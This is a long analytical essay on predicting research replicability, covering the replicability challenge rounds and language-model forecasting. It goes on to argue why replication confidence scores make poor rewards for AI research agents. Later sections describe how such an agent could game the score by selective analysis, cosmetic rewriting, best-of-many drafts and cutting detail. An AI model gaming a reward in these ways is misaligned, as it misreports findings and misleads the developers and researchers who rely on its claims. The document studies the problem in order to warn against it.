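Economics papers probably have higher reproducibility in large part because economists tend to share their data. The Center for Open Science reports that 91% of papers with shared data and code reproduced at least approximately, compared with 38% when the analysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Sharing data makes a study easier to check, but it doesn't change the sample size or whether the effect is real.

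Chance failures lower every correlation with replication, so the true links between the measures may be somewhat stronger than these estimates.

A developer who wanted an easily computed reward for a research agent might still prefer reproduction to a confidence score, because a computer can check it directly and a paper's style can't affect the result. This reward would encourage the agent to share working code and report its numbers correctly. But the agent could also earn the full reward for a study of only forty pupils, as long as the code was flawless, even though the finding might well fail to replicate with another forty.

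## Language models and the Predicting Replicability Challenge

SCORE's machine teams began work in 2019, several years before large language models were widely used. These models learn from vast amounts of text, including much of the scientific literature, so a developer may need few replication labels to turn one into a predictor. The Center for Open Science's Predicting Replicability Challenge accepted any automated method, and its first two rounds used outcomes from SCORE.

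### Three ways to use a language model

The simplest way to get a prediction from a language model is to give it the claim and its statistics, such as "pupils who took quizzes gained 8 marks, p = 0.008", and ask for the probability that a replication would succeed. The answer can vary between runs, so it helps to average several. The developer needs replication labels only to check how accurate the answers are.

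Fine-tuning continues the model's training on claims with known labels. The model gives each claim a probability *p* of replicating. The penalty is −ln *p* if the claim replicated and −ln(1 − *p*) if it failed, and training adjusts the model to reduce the total. For a claim that failed, a score of 0.9 adds a penalty of 2.30, while a score of 0.5 adds 0.69, so confident mistakes are penalised most. However, a model with billions of adjustable numbers can simply memorise a few hundred labels.

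A developer can also use the model to simulate the participants. The model answers the study's questions many times under each experimental condition, and the developer runs the original statistical test on the answers. If the effect appears, the developer forecasts that the finding will replicate. The model is given only what participants would see, so the paper's style can't affect the forecast.

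### Fourteen simulated studies

Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, tested simulation on 14 of the 28 studies in Many Labs 2. They left out the other 14 because those used materials other than text. Of the 14 they tested, nine had replicated with human participants and five had not.

One study asked people whether they would travel 20 minutes to another shop to save $20 on an item that was either cheap or expensive. People are more willing to travel when the item is cheap, although the saving is the same. Saynova and colleagues put questions like this to GPT-4o and three small open models (Llama, Qwen and Mistral), collecting 1,000 answers per condition. They repeated this at several settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

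"Machine predictions of replicability as rewards for research claims" measures success by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of predicted successes that replicated, and recall is the share of actual successes that the model predicted. F1 is low if either rate is low. The best highlighted result is an F1 of 0.77, from Mistral at a temperature of 1.0. Three studies had no usable sample at that setting, so the score is based on the other 11.

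| | Effect appeared in the simulation | No effect in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| Replicated with people | 5 | 2 |
| Failed to replicate with people | 1 | 3 |

Precision is 5/6 and recall 5/7, which gives the F1 of 0.77. But a predictor that answered "replicates" for all 11 studies would have a precision of 7/11, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.78. Mistral's accuracy is better than this predictor's by only one study, at 8 out of 11 against 7 out of 11. With so few studies, the 95% confidence interval for Mistral's accuracy runs from roughly 40% to 90%, and this setting was one of the best of the 15 combinations of model and temperature.

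The results also depended heavily on the settings. GPT-4o's F1 was 0.50, 0.67 and 0.36 at its three temperatures. In a study of whether people think it tempts fate to come to class unprepared, its simulated students showed a significant effect in the expected direction at a temperature of 0.5 and in the opposite direction at 1.0. At low temperatures a model gives almost the same answer every time, so the answers vary little and the standardised effect can become very large. Saynova and colleagues found effect sizes of up to 21.6, while none in Many Labs 2 exceeded 2.0.

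The size of a simulated sample is arbitrary too, because extra answers cost almost nothing. Two of Mistral's six predicted successes came from standardised effects of only 0.10 and 0.11, which were significant with 1,000 answers per condition but would not have been with 500. One of these two predictions was right.

Saynova and colleagues propose the method only as a way to choose studies for human replication, and they ask for tests on larger samples. The method also suits only a narrow range of studies. For example, a model can answer a question about a shopping trip, but it can't show how much pupils remember several weeks after a quiz.

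### Contamination

Many Labs 2 published its results in 2018, years before developers trained these four models. The training data might therefore have included those results, a problem known as contamination. A correct forecast would then show only that the model had memorized the outcome.

If a model's training text reveals the outcomes of 30% of the test claims, and the model is right about 60% of the rest, its measured accuracy will be 72% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6), but its accuracy on new claims will still be 60%. In this field, the extra 12 points would look like real progress.

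Contamination is easiest to see when a developer asks a model for a probability, but it can also affect simulations, because the model may give the answers that textbooks say people give. This doesn't always happen. GPT-4o's training data almost certainly included the shopping problem, which dates from 1981, but its simulated shoppers showed no significant effect at any temperature.

The cleanest protection is to collect the forecasts before anyone publishes the replications. The 30 claims that Chakravorti and colleagues used in their markets met this condition, as did the first round of the competition, for which the Center for Open Science used unpublished SCORE outcomes. Round 2 closed in January 2026, before *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* appeared on 1 April. Such a test set can be used only once, because a model trained after April 2026 may have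 SCORE's results in its training data, and a model that can search the web could look them up.

Another method is to use only events that happened after the model's training data ended, and to switch off web search. A developer can also check whether the model has memorised the test material. This check provides weaker evidence, because a model can have learned that a finding failed to replicate without being able to reproduce the replication report.

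A model can benefit from hindsight even when the replication outcomes are unpublished. SCORE's papers are many years old, so a recent model may have been trained on later criticism, citations and related studies. This evidence is fair to use when judging an old paper, but it doesn't yet exist for a claim that a research agent has just made. A predictor that depends on it would therefore do worse on new claims than on these test sets.

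### Splitting the Brier score

The competition ranked teams by Brier score. To split it into its three parts, put all claims with the same confidence score into a group. Group *k* has *n*ₖ claims with a score of *f*ₖ, and a share *r*ₖ of them replicate. There are *N* claims in all, and a share *r* of them replicate. The Brier score is then exactly

*r*(1 − *r*) − (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*r*ₖ − *r*)² + (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *r*ₖ)².

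- *r*(1 − *r*) is the uncertainty, which a forecaster can do nothing about.
- The middle term is the resolution, which measures how far the groups' replication rates differ from the base rate. It is subtracted, so more is better.
- The last term is the calibration error, which measures how far the scores are from the replication rates of their own groups.

Suppose a predictor sorts 20 claims into two groups of ten. Seven replicate in the upper group and three in the lower, so the base rate is 50%, the uncertainty is 0.25 and the resolution is 0.2², or 0.04. The Brier score then depends on the probability the predictor assigns to each group.

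| Scores for the two groups | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.27 |

All three versions rank the claims identically, but the overconfident one scores worse than a constant prediction of 0.5. A predictor with a Brier score above 0.25 can therefore still be informative.

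### The three rounds

Teams received training data from earlier replication projects, which initially included about 300 outcomes. For each test claim, they got details of the article, the text of the claim and, where available, the effect size and p-value. One claim in Round 1 was that people feel more pressed for time when they perceive more conflict between their goals (p = 0.006). Each team could submit up to three sets of scores, and the Center for Open Science awarded prizes based on each team's best set.

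| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring period | October 2025 | November 2025 to January 2026 | April to June 2026 |
| Source of the replications | SCORE | SCORE | Replicability Project: Health Behavior |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Base rate | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams whose best model beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Gap in replication rate between top- and bottom-scored fifths | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

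In Round 1, all ten teams did better than random numbers between 0 and 1, which have an expected Brier score of 0.33, but worse than always predicting 0.5. The teams' scores contained almost no information about replicability, since claims replicated about half the time whether their scores were high or low.

Predictions were much better in Round 2. Median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and median accuracy from 51% to 63%, according to the Center for Open Science's preprint on the first two rounds. Of the claims in the top fifth of scores, 78% replicated, compared with 33% in the bottom fifth. Scores for claims that replicated still overlapped a great deal with scores for claims that failed. According to the Center for Open Science, the former centred on a little below 0.6 and the latter on about 0.5.

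Round 3 started with 46 claims, but only 41 had completed replications. The highest-scoring fifth of claims replicated 61% of the time, and the lowest-scoring fifth 29%. The Center for Open Science notes that the highest-scoring claims replicated much less often than their scores implied, so the models were overconfident about them.

The decomposition of the Brier score helps explain why seven teams scored worse than the baseline even though the models could distinguish claims that replicate from those that don't. Suppose replication rates fall evenly from the top fifth of scores to the bottom fifth. The resolution is then half the square of the difference in replication rate between the top and middle fifths, or 0.225²/2 in Round 2.

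| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.249 | 0.247 | 0.249 |
| Estimated resolution | below 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.013 |
| Brier score with perfect calibration | 0.249 | 0.222 | 0.236 |
| Typical calibration miss that brings the score back to 0.25 | about 3 points | 17 points | 12 points |

These estimates are rough and describe the teams' best models taken together. They suggest that a model's predictions could miss the true replication rates by a typical 17 percentage points in Round 2, but only 12 in Round 3, and still match the baseline. Resolution in Round 1 was so low that nearly any departure from the base rate made the score worse.

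The split also shows that beating 0.25 is a low bar. In Round 2, a team could have achieved a Brier score of 0.248 by giving every claim a score of 0.52, the base rate of Round 1. The same approach would not have beaten 0.25 in Round 3, where a constant 0.54, the average base rate of the first two rounds, would have scored about 0.254. The median AUC is better evidence of progress, because a constant score has an AUC of 0.5.

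### What changed between rounds

Before Round 2, the organisers released the outcomes of Round 1 for training. This added 132 labels to the original 300 or so. The new labels came from the same project as the new test claims, with the same mix of fields and the same rules for running replications. Seven new teams also joined, but they can't account for the whole improvement, because all eight returning teams went from scores worse than 0.25 to scores better than 0.25.

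The released labels might have helped in a less useful way, through data leakage. SCORE's published results cover 274 claims from 164 papers, and the two rounds used 262 claims in total. If both rounds drew on that set and the organisers split some papers' claims between rounds, teams would have known the outcomes of other claims from those papers. Claims from the same paper often share a sample and a research team, so the outcome of one helps predict the outcome of another. Comparing the lists of papers in the two rounds would show whether any paper appeared in both.

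Round 3 was a harder test of transfer, because its replications came from a different project. Three things could explain the weaker results:

- Teams may have expected too many successes. The Center for Open Science suggests that they anchored on the earlier base rates. If every score was 8 points too high, this alone would add 0.006 to the calibration error, nearly half of what a typical Round 3 model could afford.
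- What the models had learned from SCORE may apply less well to research on health behaviour. That would reduce resolution, and it would leave a model's highest scores too high.
- It may be chance. A fifth of 41 claims is about eight, so for a single model the gap between top and bottom fifths has a standard error of over 20 points. All the teams scored the same 41 claims, so combining their results reduces this uncertainty only partly.

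The lower base rate might also be due to chance. Even if the true rate were 54%, a sample of 41 claims would have a rate of 46% or lower about one time in five.

A base rate also depends on how replicators choose their sample sizes. Vu and Faridani estimate that the sample-size rules in three large projects raised replication rates by 30% to 36% compared with replications the same size as the originals, so a 40% rate would become 52% to 54%. A predictor trained on one project could be badly calibrated for another even if the original research was equally good in both.

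The evidence suggests that prediction transfers partially, though Round 3 doesn't settle this. The order of the scores seems to hold up better than their calibration. If the calibration error is uniform, a modest number of new labels could correct it.

### The distance to 0.20

The organisers' target is a Brier score consistently below 0.20. Under the bell-curve assumption used above for SCORE's forecasts, a perfectly calibrated model with Round 2's median AUC of 0.66 would score about 0.23. It would need an AUC of about 0.76 to reach 0.20. That was also the median AUC of SCORE's human forecasters, so a model that only matched their AUC would need perfect calibration to reach 0.20.

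Better calibration alone won't close the gap. A typical Round 2 model would have to roughly double its resolution, so that about 82% of the claims in its top fifth replicated and 18% of those in its bottom fifth. Improvement beyond that may be limited, because chance failures in the replications could keep even a perfect model's score near 0.18.

The best entries were presumably closer to the target than the median entry. The Center for Open Science describes the top Round 2 models as matching or beating earlier predictions for the same claims, depending on the comparison. But the 15 teams could submit up to 45 sets of scores in total, so the best score is partly due to luck. Rankings are even less reliable in Round 3. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a forecaster with noisy probabilities beats a perfect one in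 24% of 50-question tournaments.

In its reports on the three rounds, the Center for Open Science doesn't name the winning teams or describe their methods. The gains might have come from language models, better use of the p-values that every team received, or both. A formula using only those p-values would be a harder baseline to beat than 0.5, and would help show what the more elaborate systems added. The rules require all teams to publish their scores and a detailed description of their methods when the competition ends. The Center for Open Science also promised a fuller analysis for autumn 2026, including a comparison with SCORE's automated predictions.

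### Newer tests of frontier models

Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on a related task in *SciPredict*. Given the set-up of an experiment in physics, chemistry or biology, the models had to predict its result. To avoid contamination, the researchers wrote the 405 questions from papers published after 31 March 2025, later than the models' training data. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time, and human experts about 20%. These figures aren't comparable with accuracy in predicting replication, because many questions required a number or a written answer, and guessing rarely gets those right.

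The larger difference was that experts knew better than the models which of their predictions to trust. Experts were right about 5% of the time on results they considered unpredictable without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever confidence they reported. Background knowledge chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 points, while background generated by the models often lowered it.

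PsyPost's *Large language models outperform experts in predicting neuroscience discoveries* describes an exception, BrainBench, on which models predicted results better than neuroscientists did and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The researchers also checked that memorisation didn't explain the models' success. How well a model's confidence can be trusted evidently depends on the field and the form of the question.

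A third test, CUSP, compares how well models explain scientific advances with how well they forecast them. It covers 4,760 scientific events that took place after the models' training data ended, according to the Russian news article *ИИ научился объяснять открытия, но не предсказывать их* (2026). GPT-5.4 chose the right mechanism behind an advance 79% of the time, but correctly predicted whether the advance would happen only 49% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Web search limited to earlier material helped when the model lacked a fact, but the gap between explaining and forecasting remained. Human experts judged feasibility correctly 73% of the time, compared with 52.5% for an older model, GPT-4o.

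Predicting replication is a different task, since the original study has already reported a result, but the CUSP result suggests how a language model could go wrong. Published claims nearly always come with a plausible mechanism, including most of those that fail to replicate, so a model that is good at recognising plausible mechanisms may still be poor at predicting which claims will replicate.

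The Center for Open Science and three universities are building a more direct test with funding from Open Philanthropy. In this benchmark, agents based on language models forecast the outcomes of replications before anyone has observed them. Teams of human experts will assess some of the same papers without knowing which ones other researchers are replicating.

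## Why an accurate predictor can still be a bad reward

Replication predictors may become more accurate as researchers run more replications. That would make them better at picking out papers to check, but it wouldn't necessarily make them good rewards. The case against rewarding an agent with a confidence score has four premises:

1. The score depends on features of a paper that correlate with replication.
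2. An author can change some of those features without making the finding more likely to replicate.
3. Changing them is cheaper than running a better study.
4. An agent that earns the score will take the cheaper route.

If all four hold, training will raise an agent's scores by much more than it raises the replication rate of its claims.

Nearly all the predictors built so far rely on correlations. Altmejd and colleagues call their random forest "theory agnostic by design". They warn that its correlations don't identify causes, so changing research practices to suit the model could have unknown consequences. The link between low p-values and replication is well understood, but it depends on authors reporting the analysis they planned, and a reward could lead them to report a different one. Forecasts from simulated participants don't depend on the paper's wording, but an agent could still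 choose questions on which language models happen to show large effects.

### A calibrated score that an agent can game

Suppose studies in some field differ in method quality, *m*, which runs from 0 to 1 in ordinary papers. The probability that a claim replicates is

0.5 + 0.5*m*.

A developer builds a predictor that uses method quality and a surface cue, *c*, such as a plain and confident style. Its confidence score is

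0.5 + 0.3*m* + 0.2*c*.

In ordinary papers, the researchers with the best methods also write the most plainly, and *c* always equals *m*. The score then equals the true probability of replication, so it is perfectly calibrated and no predictor could do better on these papers. If all levels of quality are equally common, its AUC is 0.72 and its Brier score is 0.17.

A research agent can choose *m* and *c* separately. Measured in the same units as the reward, method quality costs it *m*²/2 and the cue costs 0.1*c*²/2, so a given level of the cue costs a tenth as much as the same level of quality. The agent maximises

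0.5 + 0.3*m* + 0.2*c* − *m*²/2 − 0.1*c*²/2.

The agent improves its methods until the effort of a further small improvement equals the gain in score. The effort per unit of improvement is *m*, and the score rises by 0.3 per unit, so the agent stops at *m* = 0.3. Raising the cue takes 0.1*c* of effort per unit and adds 0.2 per unit to the score, so the agent stops raising it at *c* = 2.

| What the agent earns | *m* | *c* | Confidence score | True probability |
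|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The score | 0.3 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| The score, with the cue limited to 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| The true probability | 0.5 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The agent rewarded with the predictor's confidence score gets a nearly perfect score, but about a third of its claims fail to replicate. Across all of this agent's claims, the predictor has a Brier score of 0.34, which is worse than always answering 0.5. The confidence score also ranks the agents in the wrong order. The agent rewarded with the true probability of replication runs better studies, but its confidence score is only 0.65 because it has no reason to polish its style.

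The best defence of such a reward is that it still improves studies. In the example, it raises the true probability from 0.50 with no reward to 0.65, which is more than half the improvement the ideal reward achieves. A developer who only wanted somewhat better studies, and never used the scores to decide what to believe, might accept that.

However, this partial success depends on work on style taking nothing away from work on methods. Suppose instead that the agent has a fixed amount of effort, and that one unit raises either *m* by 1 or *c* by 10. A unit spent on methods adds 0.3 to the score, while a unit spent on style adds 2. The agent would then put all its effort into style until the cue reached its limit.

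The developer could not have discovered this problem by testing on ordinary papers. Since *c* equals *m* in all of them, the formulas 0.5 + 0.5*m* and 0.5 + 0.5*c* would fit just as well as the one the developer chose. An agent rewarded by the first would choose *m* = 0.5, and one rewarded by the second would choose *m* = 0. To tell the formulas apart, the developer would need papers in which someone had changed the style without changing the methods.

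In practice, a cue never matches method quality perfectly, so a model with enough data and a direct measure of quality could learn that the cue adds nothing once quality is known. Real predictors have only a few hundred labels and a few rough indicators of quality, such as sample size, so they have to rely partly on cues.

### Changing five real features

For each feature of a real paper, we can ask whether changing it would make the finding more likely to replicate.

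| Feature | Change that improves the finding's chances | Change that improves only the score |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | Recruit more pupils | Count quiz answers as if they were pupils |
| P-value | Run a larger or more precise study | Try more analyses and report the best |
| Interaction effect | Test it on a much larger sample | Present it as a main effect in one subgroup |
| Paper length | None | Cut pages |
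| Named entities | None | Remove names of people and places |

**Sample size** is the best of the five to reward, if someone verifies it, but a predictor trained on past studies may reward it too little. Researchers often use large samples because they expect a small effect, and small effects are harder to replicate, so past data can hide the benefit of a larger sample. Altmejd and colleagues suspect that something similar explains why the sample sizes of the replications made no visible difference to their model's predictions. An agent rewarded by such a model might run smaller studies than it should.

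The **p-value** is a harder case because good and bad research can both lower it. Suppose one in ten of the effects an agent looks for is real, and each real effect is a gain of 4 marks. The agent reports a finding when p is 0.01 or less in the expected direction. The standard error is 3 marks in its standard study and 1.5 marks in a study with four times as many pupils. Later replications succeed for 90% of real effects and 2.5% of effects that aren't real.

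| How the agent looks for p ≤ 0.01 | Studies that give a finding | Findings that are real | Findings that replicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard study, one analysis | 1.5% | 70% | 64% |
| Four times the pupils, one analysis | 5.8% | 92% | 83% |
| Standard study, best of 20 analyses | 17.5% | 51% | 47% |

Recruiting more pupils and searching both produce more low p-values, but recruiting raises the replication rate from 64% to 83%, while searching lowers it to 47%. Yet searching produces three times as many findings as the larger study and needs no extra pupils. A predictor that uses only the p-value would give all of these findings similar scores. Adding the sample size would help it distinguish the second row from the third, but an agent can also search through a large dataset.

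The table treats the 20 analyses as independent, so it overstates how many findings the search would produce.

Interaction effects rarely replicated in Altmejd and colleagues' data, and they think discouraging researchers from looking for interactions could be an improvement. Researchers might stop searching for interactions that their samples are too small to detect, or might run larger studies, which would also raise their scores. This seems right for researchers who find interactions by accident. But if an agent learns to avoid interactions altogether, its replication rate will rise partly because it has stopped asking whom a treatment helps. In a study of quizzes, it could also analyse only the weakest pupils and report that quizzes help them. A coder would record this as a main effect, although the agent found it through the same search of subgroups.

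Altmejd and colleagues give paper length as an example of harmless gaming. If authors shortened their papers to improve their scores, length would gradually stop predicting replicability. That does little damage if an editor uses the score as one input among several and the developers update the model. It does more damage in training, where every reward gain from cutting pages makes the agent more likely to cut pages again. The cuts may also remove details that replicators need, and published papers already omit many such details.

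Mottelson and Kontogiorgos found that the number of named entities was among the strongest language correlates of replicability. Deleting the name of a school or a supplier takes no effort and does not change the result.

Altmejd and colleagues describe some responses related to who wrote the paper as truly unwanted. Using the authors' seniority and gender as features could lead to discrimination. Dropping these variables would reduce accuracy only slightly, but other features could still carry the same information. With human authors, a score like this could affect who gets to work on a study. An agent could raise its score by changing the author list.

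### How cheap it is to change the text

Crockett and colleagues warned that authors could easily reword their papers to suit a text predictor. Two of them write in *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* that the model therefore "wouldn't be useful for long". They expect the problem to be worst when the score affects important decisions such as funding.

Their post doesn't test this by rewriting papers and scoring them again. Doing it may also be harder than it sounds for a human author. Even Yang and colleagues couldn't tell which patterns their model relied on, and changing a few sentences would barely affect an average over the whole paper.

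An agent with access to the scores can write many versions of a paper and keep the highest-scoring one, without understanding the patterns that affect the score. If rewriting typically moves the score up or down by 0.05, the best of 100 versions will score about 0.13 above the average. Writing them might take minutes, while recruiting another hundred pupils could take a school term.

The effort saved by rewriting a claim instead of collecting more data is smaller in some kinds of research. An agent that runs computer experiments may be able to produce more data almost as easily as more text, which makes honest improvement competitive with rewriting. But an agent with a fixed historical dataset can't enlarge its sample, so it can only raise its reward through better analysis, selective analysis or rewriting.

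### The forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways that pursuing a metric can break its connection with the goal. They call the person who uses the metric the regulator. Here, the regulator is the developer, the metric is the confidence score, and the goal is replication.

**Regressional Goodhart** comes from noise. In the simplest model, the metric equals the goal plus a random error. The papers with the highest scores tend to have errors in their favor as well as good findings. If the error varies as much as the goal, a paper 10 points above average on the metric is on average only 5 points above average on the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no imperfect metric can avoid this effect. Calibration corrects the expected overestimate, because a calibrated score of 0.9 already allows for luck, but the highest-scoring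 papers still won't be exactly the most replicable ones.

How much harm it does to select papers by their predicted score depends on how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that selection does little harm if the errors follow a bell curve. If very large errors are common enough, though, the metric and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores. This could happen if most rewrites barely changed a paper's score but a few raised it enormously. An agent that kept only its highest-scoring papers would mostly keep those few rewrites.

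**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when optimizing a metric leads to cases unlike those in which people observed its relationship to the goal. The agent in the worked example sets the cue at 2, although it never exceeds 1 in ordinary papers. The predictor may always have been too simple, in ways that didn't matter for ordinary papers, or the relationship itself may change, as when the p-values come from an agent that runs 500 analyses per study.

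**Causal Goodhart** occurs when the regulator's intervention breaks the link between metric and goal. A teacher who changes pupils' marks raises the metric without teaching them anything. Increasing a feature that shares a cause with the goal can also raise the metric without advancing the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this with answer length, a close parallel to paper length.

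**Adversarial Goodhart** involves an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. In one version, the cobra effect, the regulator offers an incentive based on the metric, and the agent raises the metric through a cause that the regulator had overlooked or that had never varied before. The name comes from a story in which the colonial government in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The worked example matches this version most closely, and the overlooked cause there is the agent's freedom to choose its style. In another version, the agent already has its own aim and knows how the regulator will select. For example, a company that wanted a weak finding published could write it up in whatever way scored best.

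These problems need different remedies. Calibration helps with noise, and scoring only familiar kinds of papers helps with extremes, but neither is enough when an agent changes a cue directly. In the worked example, limiting the cue to 1 still leaves the score 0.14 too high.

### Strategic classification

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model gaming as a two-player game. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting cases. Contestant sees the rule and can change a case before Jury judges it, but loses points for every change. Acceptance is worth 1 point to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant makes a change that leads to acceptance if it loses less than 2 points by doing so. Jury wants its decisions to match the correct label of the original case.

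The paper's opening example is the number of books in a pupil's home, which correlates strongly with success at school. If a school admitted pupils on this basis, parents could get their children in by buying books that nobody reads.

Suppose a journal uses paper length in this way and wants to accept only papers that were originally 30 pages or shorter. Cutting a page reduces an author's utility by 0.1, so authors will cut up to 19 pages. With a limit of 30 pages, drafts of up to 49 pages would get in. With a limit of 11 pages, only drafts of up to 30 pages would get in, as intended, but every author with a draft of 12 to 30 pages would have to cut it.

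Hardt and colleagues prove that a similar approach works for a broad class of costs, which they call separable. A cost is separable if it equals max{0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*)}, where *x* is the original case and *y* the changed one. For these costs, an efficient algorithm can get as close as desired to the best possible accuracy against a strategic Contestant. For costs in general, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to exist. On spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their approach beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and their estimate of the costs was wrong.

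This approach is less useful for research agents. If cutting a page takes no effort, the agent can meet any length limit, so the journal has to stop using length altogether. In the model, each case also has a correct label that the changes don't affect. That assumption fits a human author polishing a finished study, but an agent may choose the study itself in response to the score. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) identifies this assumption and allows changes to some features to affect the true outcome.

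Hardt and colleagues don't consider keeping the predictor secret a robust defense against gaming, because it may leak and outsiders can often infer how it works from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies the case in which the party being classified has to estimate the classification rule from examples. Secrecy offers especially little protection during training, because the agent learns from every reward how the predictor scored one of its papers. It can get thousands of these examples without seeing the formula.

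### When a score can make an agent work better

An agent can respond to a score without gaming it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when an evaluator can get agents to invest the kind of effort it wants. In their model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions, each of which raises one or more features. The evaluator sees only the features and combines them into a score that never falls when a feature rises.

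The answer depends on how easily the agent can replace the desired action. Kleinberg and Raghavan define κ as the smallest total effort, on any mix of actions, that raises every feature at least as much as one unit of effort on the desired action does. κ can't exceed 1, because one unit of effort on the desired action always suffices.

- If κ is less than 1, no such score will induce the agent to put any effort into the desired action.
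- If κ equals 1, some weighted sum of the features will induce the agent to put all its effort into it.

In the main example of "How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?", a teacher grades pupils on a test and on homework. Cheating raises the test mark and copying raises the homework mark, while studying raises both. The same setup can describe a research agent whose score combines statistical strength with a clear account of the methods.

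| One unit of effort on | Gain in statistical strength | Gain in clarity of methods |
|---|---|---|
| Running a better study | 2 | 2 |
| Searching through analyses | 3 | 0 |
| Polishing the text | 0 | 3 |

If the score counts only statistical strength, the agent will search through analyses. If both features have a weight of one half, a unit of effort on a better study adds 2 to the score, while a unit spent on searching or polishing adds 1.5, so the agent will run better studies. Equal weights work because matching the effect of one unit of good research on both features takes two-thirds of a unit of searching and two-thirds of a unit of polishing, or four-thirds of a unit in total.

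If each shortcut raised its feature by 10 instead of 3, imitation would take only 0.4 units of effort, and no choice of weights would help. An agent that can rewrite a paper in seconds is probably closer to this case. The developer would have to add a feature that no shortcut can raise, such as a number of participants that an independent body has confirmed. That would bring κ back to 1, but only for recruiting participants, so the agent could still measure the wrong thing in a very large sample.

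Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows how each action affects each feature and that the agent responds optimally. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this line of work to agents that don't fully know the scoring rule or the causes behind the features.

### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, formally distinguish gaming from improvement. The improvement from a score is the average true outcome after people respond to the score, minus the average before. If this is positive, the score incentivises improvement; otherwise, it incentivises gaming.

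By this definition, the score in the worked example incentivises improvement in an agent that would otherwise make no effort, because the true probability rises by 0.15. The definition doesn't require the score to stay accurate, so a score that is far too high can still meet it.

Their main theorem is about how hard it is to design such a score. Suppose we know which variables are directly linked but not which of each pair affects the other. Suppose also that whenever one variable affects another, some change to the first raises the second on average. Now suppose a procedure could, for any costs, either find a score that incentivises improvement or correctly report that none exists. Miller and colleagues prove that using this procedure once per link would be enough to work out the direction of every link. Observational data generally can't reveal those directions, so the procedure must use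 causal knowledge from somewhere else.

For example, suppose papers that share their data replicate more often. If sharing makes researchers more careful, rewarding it will improve their findings. But if careful researchers are simply more willing to share, a careless agent can upload its data and get the same reward. A predictor trained on published papers would give sharing the same weight in both cases. To find out which is true, someone would have to require sharing from a random half of a group of researchers or agents and compare the two halves' replication rates.

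Miller and colleagues stress that good incentives are still possible under the theorem, but that developers are unlikely to design them without some causal reasoning, such as an experiment or a well-supported theory.

They also provide the best counterexample to the idea that a score must use only causes of the outcome. In their model, effort *X* raises the true outcome *Y*, and *Y* raises a visible sign *Z*. The score depends only on *Z*, and changing *Z* directly does not affect *Y*. The score still incentivises improvement if changing *X* and *Z* together is easier than changing *Z* alone.

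A low p-value is a consequence of the data and doesn't make an effect real. But if a system outside the agent's control recorded every analysis, and the predictor corrected for their number, the agent would no longer gain by trying analyses until one gave a low p-value. The easiest way to get a low p-value might then be to run a larger study. Whether the p-value is a good feature to reward therefore depends partly on what else the developer can observe.

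### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have faced a similar problem for decades. A trial may measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes, because blood pressure responds sooner. Researchers call the quick measure a surrogate endpoint and the outcome that matters the true endpoint.

In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for surrogates. A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. *Informed decision‐making* sets out the conditions for applying this criterion. The surrogate must predict the true endpoint and, most importantly, must capture the whole relationship between the treatment and the true endpoint. Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, knowing who received the treatment should not help us predict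 their outcomes.

For a replication predictor, the treatment is training an agent on the score, the surrogate is the score, and the true endpoint is replication. The criterion requires that claims with the same score replicate equally often whether or not their author was trained on the score. Among claims scored 0.99 in the worked example, 99% of ordinary claims replicate, compared with 65% of the agent's. The predictor therefore fails as a surrogate, even though it is as accurate as possible on ordinary papers.

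Even meeting the Prentice criterion isn't enough to validate a surrogate. *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* shows that, when the criterion holds, a treatment that affects the true endpoint must also affect the surrogate, but an effect on the surrogate doesn't prove an effect on the true endpoint. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) adds that the criterion can hold for a population even if the surrogate is misleading for some individuals. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

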